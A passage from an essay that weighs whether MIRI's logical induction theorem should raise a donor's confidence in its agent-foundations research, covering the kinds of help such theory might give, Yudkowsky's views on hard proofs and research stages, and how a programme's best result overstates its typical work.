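Taken literally, Zhu's test cannot work for a real computer. A machine with a fixed amount of memory must eventually repeat itself, so if its prices converge, they stop changing. A program could then calculate their final values, which is impossible for a logical inductor. The test could apply only to an approximate version of the criterion. A commenter also disputed the motive, writing that conceptual clarity was a key aim of the research but formal verification was not. The commenter compared AI developers to people trying to build a space rocket before anyone had invented calculus.

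The question is hard to answer partly because people defending HRAD have had different kinds of help in mind. Rice and Manheim distinguished four kinds in 2022.

| How HRAD might help | What has to be true | What logical induction contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility: it sheds light on some topics relevant to safety | Very little else | A clearer idea of one such topic |
| Deconfusion: people who understand agency better can align AI | Even an imprecise theory is enough to help | Less confusion about probabilities in mathematics |
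| Precise specification: people build an agent from a theory they understand | A precise theory exists, and at least one safe AI can follow from it | A precise theory of belief, but not of action |
| Prediction: the theory forecasts roughly what any agent will do | A precise theory covers AI systems however people built them | Almost nothing, since the criterion allows any prices for any finite time |

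Incidental utility is the easiest case to defend, but it gives a funder no reason to prefer HRAD to other safety research. Each of the other cases makes HRAD a top priority only if research on the safety of machine learning is also unlikely to succeed. Dewey went from 20% to 10% because he expected other research to do much of the work of aligning AI, and logical induction has no bearing on that expectation.

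According to Rice and Manheim, MIRI's staff have mostly argued for deconfusion. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to still hold after the many steps between a better concept and a safe machine. Others, including Christiano, have suspected that the details of good reasoning are simply messy.

The theorem slightly supports the fourth premise, because so many desirable properties follow from one short criterion, as one would hope to see if good reasoning had a simple core. My example was therefore slightly unfair in holding the 10% fixed. But most of those properties appear only in the limit, and reasoning well in limited time may still be messy.

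Rice and Manheim also record a worry that HRAD could do harm by making AI more capable before anyone knows how to align it. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, gave this as a reason for giving up research on the subject. Nate Soares took the possibility seriously in 2018, and did not know whether MIRI's work would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which guards against rounding errors but doesn't speed up the calculation. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. A donor who hopes logical induction will be as useful as probability theory should therefore also expect it to help people who are not working on safety.

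### Are hard proofs a good sign?

The full logical induction paper has about 130 pages, but an email by Yudkowsky weakens the case for treating a long proof as a reason to donate. He wrote it before the 2016 reviews, and Soares published it with his own comments on them. Yudkowsky took hard-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI's researchers were still "flailing around", and he thought the complicated parts would not carry over to real AI systems.

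The paper can pass this test because most of its pages derive consequences from a criterion that can be roughly stated in one sentence. Yudkowsky's example of a good result was Pearl's work on causal models, whose core idea is simple, though much of what can be said about it is difficult. Logical induction may well be similar. But a donor who admired the paper for its formidable-looking proofs was admiring the part Yudkowsky considered less valuable.

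Yudkowsky also described the stages of progress he expected, using the problem of an off switch. People begin by joking that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. Then someone recognises a definite open problem: how to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses it. A solution that ignores limits on computing power follows, and one that works with the machine learning methods of the day comes only "much later". By this scheme, logical induction has reached the third stage for much of the problem it addresses. That is real progress, but it is the last stage that would make a machine safer.

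### The best of many attempts

MIRI called logical induction possibly its most significant technical result, so donors were seeing the best of everything it had tried. Any programme's best result looks better than its typical work, and donors should allow for that when they use the result to judge the programme.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme has produced twenty results. Each result has an independent 15% chance of being excellent if the programme is strong, and a 5% chance if it is ordinary. A donor starts out thinking the two kinds of programme are equally likely. If the donor picks one result at random and it is excellent, the probability that the programme is strong rises from 50% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 75%.

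But suppose the programme shows the donor its best result. A strong programme has at least one excellent result 96% of the time, and an ordinary one 64% of the time, so the probability that the programme is strong rises only to 60%. If the donor then learns that the other nineteen results were not excellent, it falls to about 27%, because a strong programme would usually have had more than one. Whether the theorem is evidence for or against the programme therefore depends on the programme's other results.

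Besides logical induction, MIRI counted its work on decision theory and on reflective oracles as successes. Soares had also named logical uncertainty as one of five target problems before Garrabrant made his breakthrough. That makes luck a less likely explanation than if MIRI had chosen the target afterwards, though five problems gave it five chances to succeed.

One of the advisers who reviewed the April 2016 papers for Open Philanthropy gave double Q-learning as an example of more promising research. It addresses the same error. In ordinary Q-learning, a program learns from experience how valuable each action is. Its estimates are noisy, and it relies on the highest one, which is often highest partly by luck, so it becomes too optimistic. Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to judge its value, and it made working systems perform better. Soares agreed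 that such research deserved effort, but thought the machine learning community would do it without MIRI.

A funder can use the same remedy. An impressive theorem is a good reason to look closely at a programme, but the funder should then judge it by other results, chosen without regard to how impressive they are.
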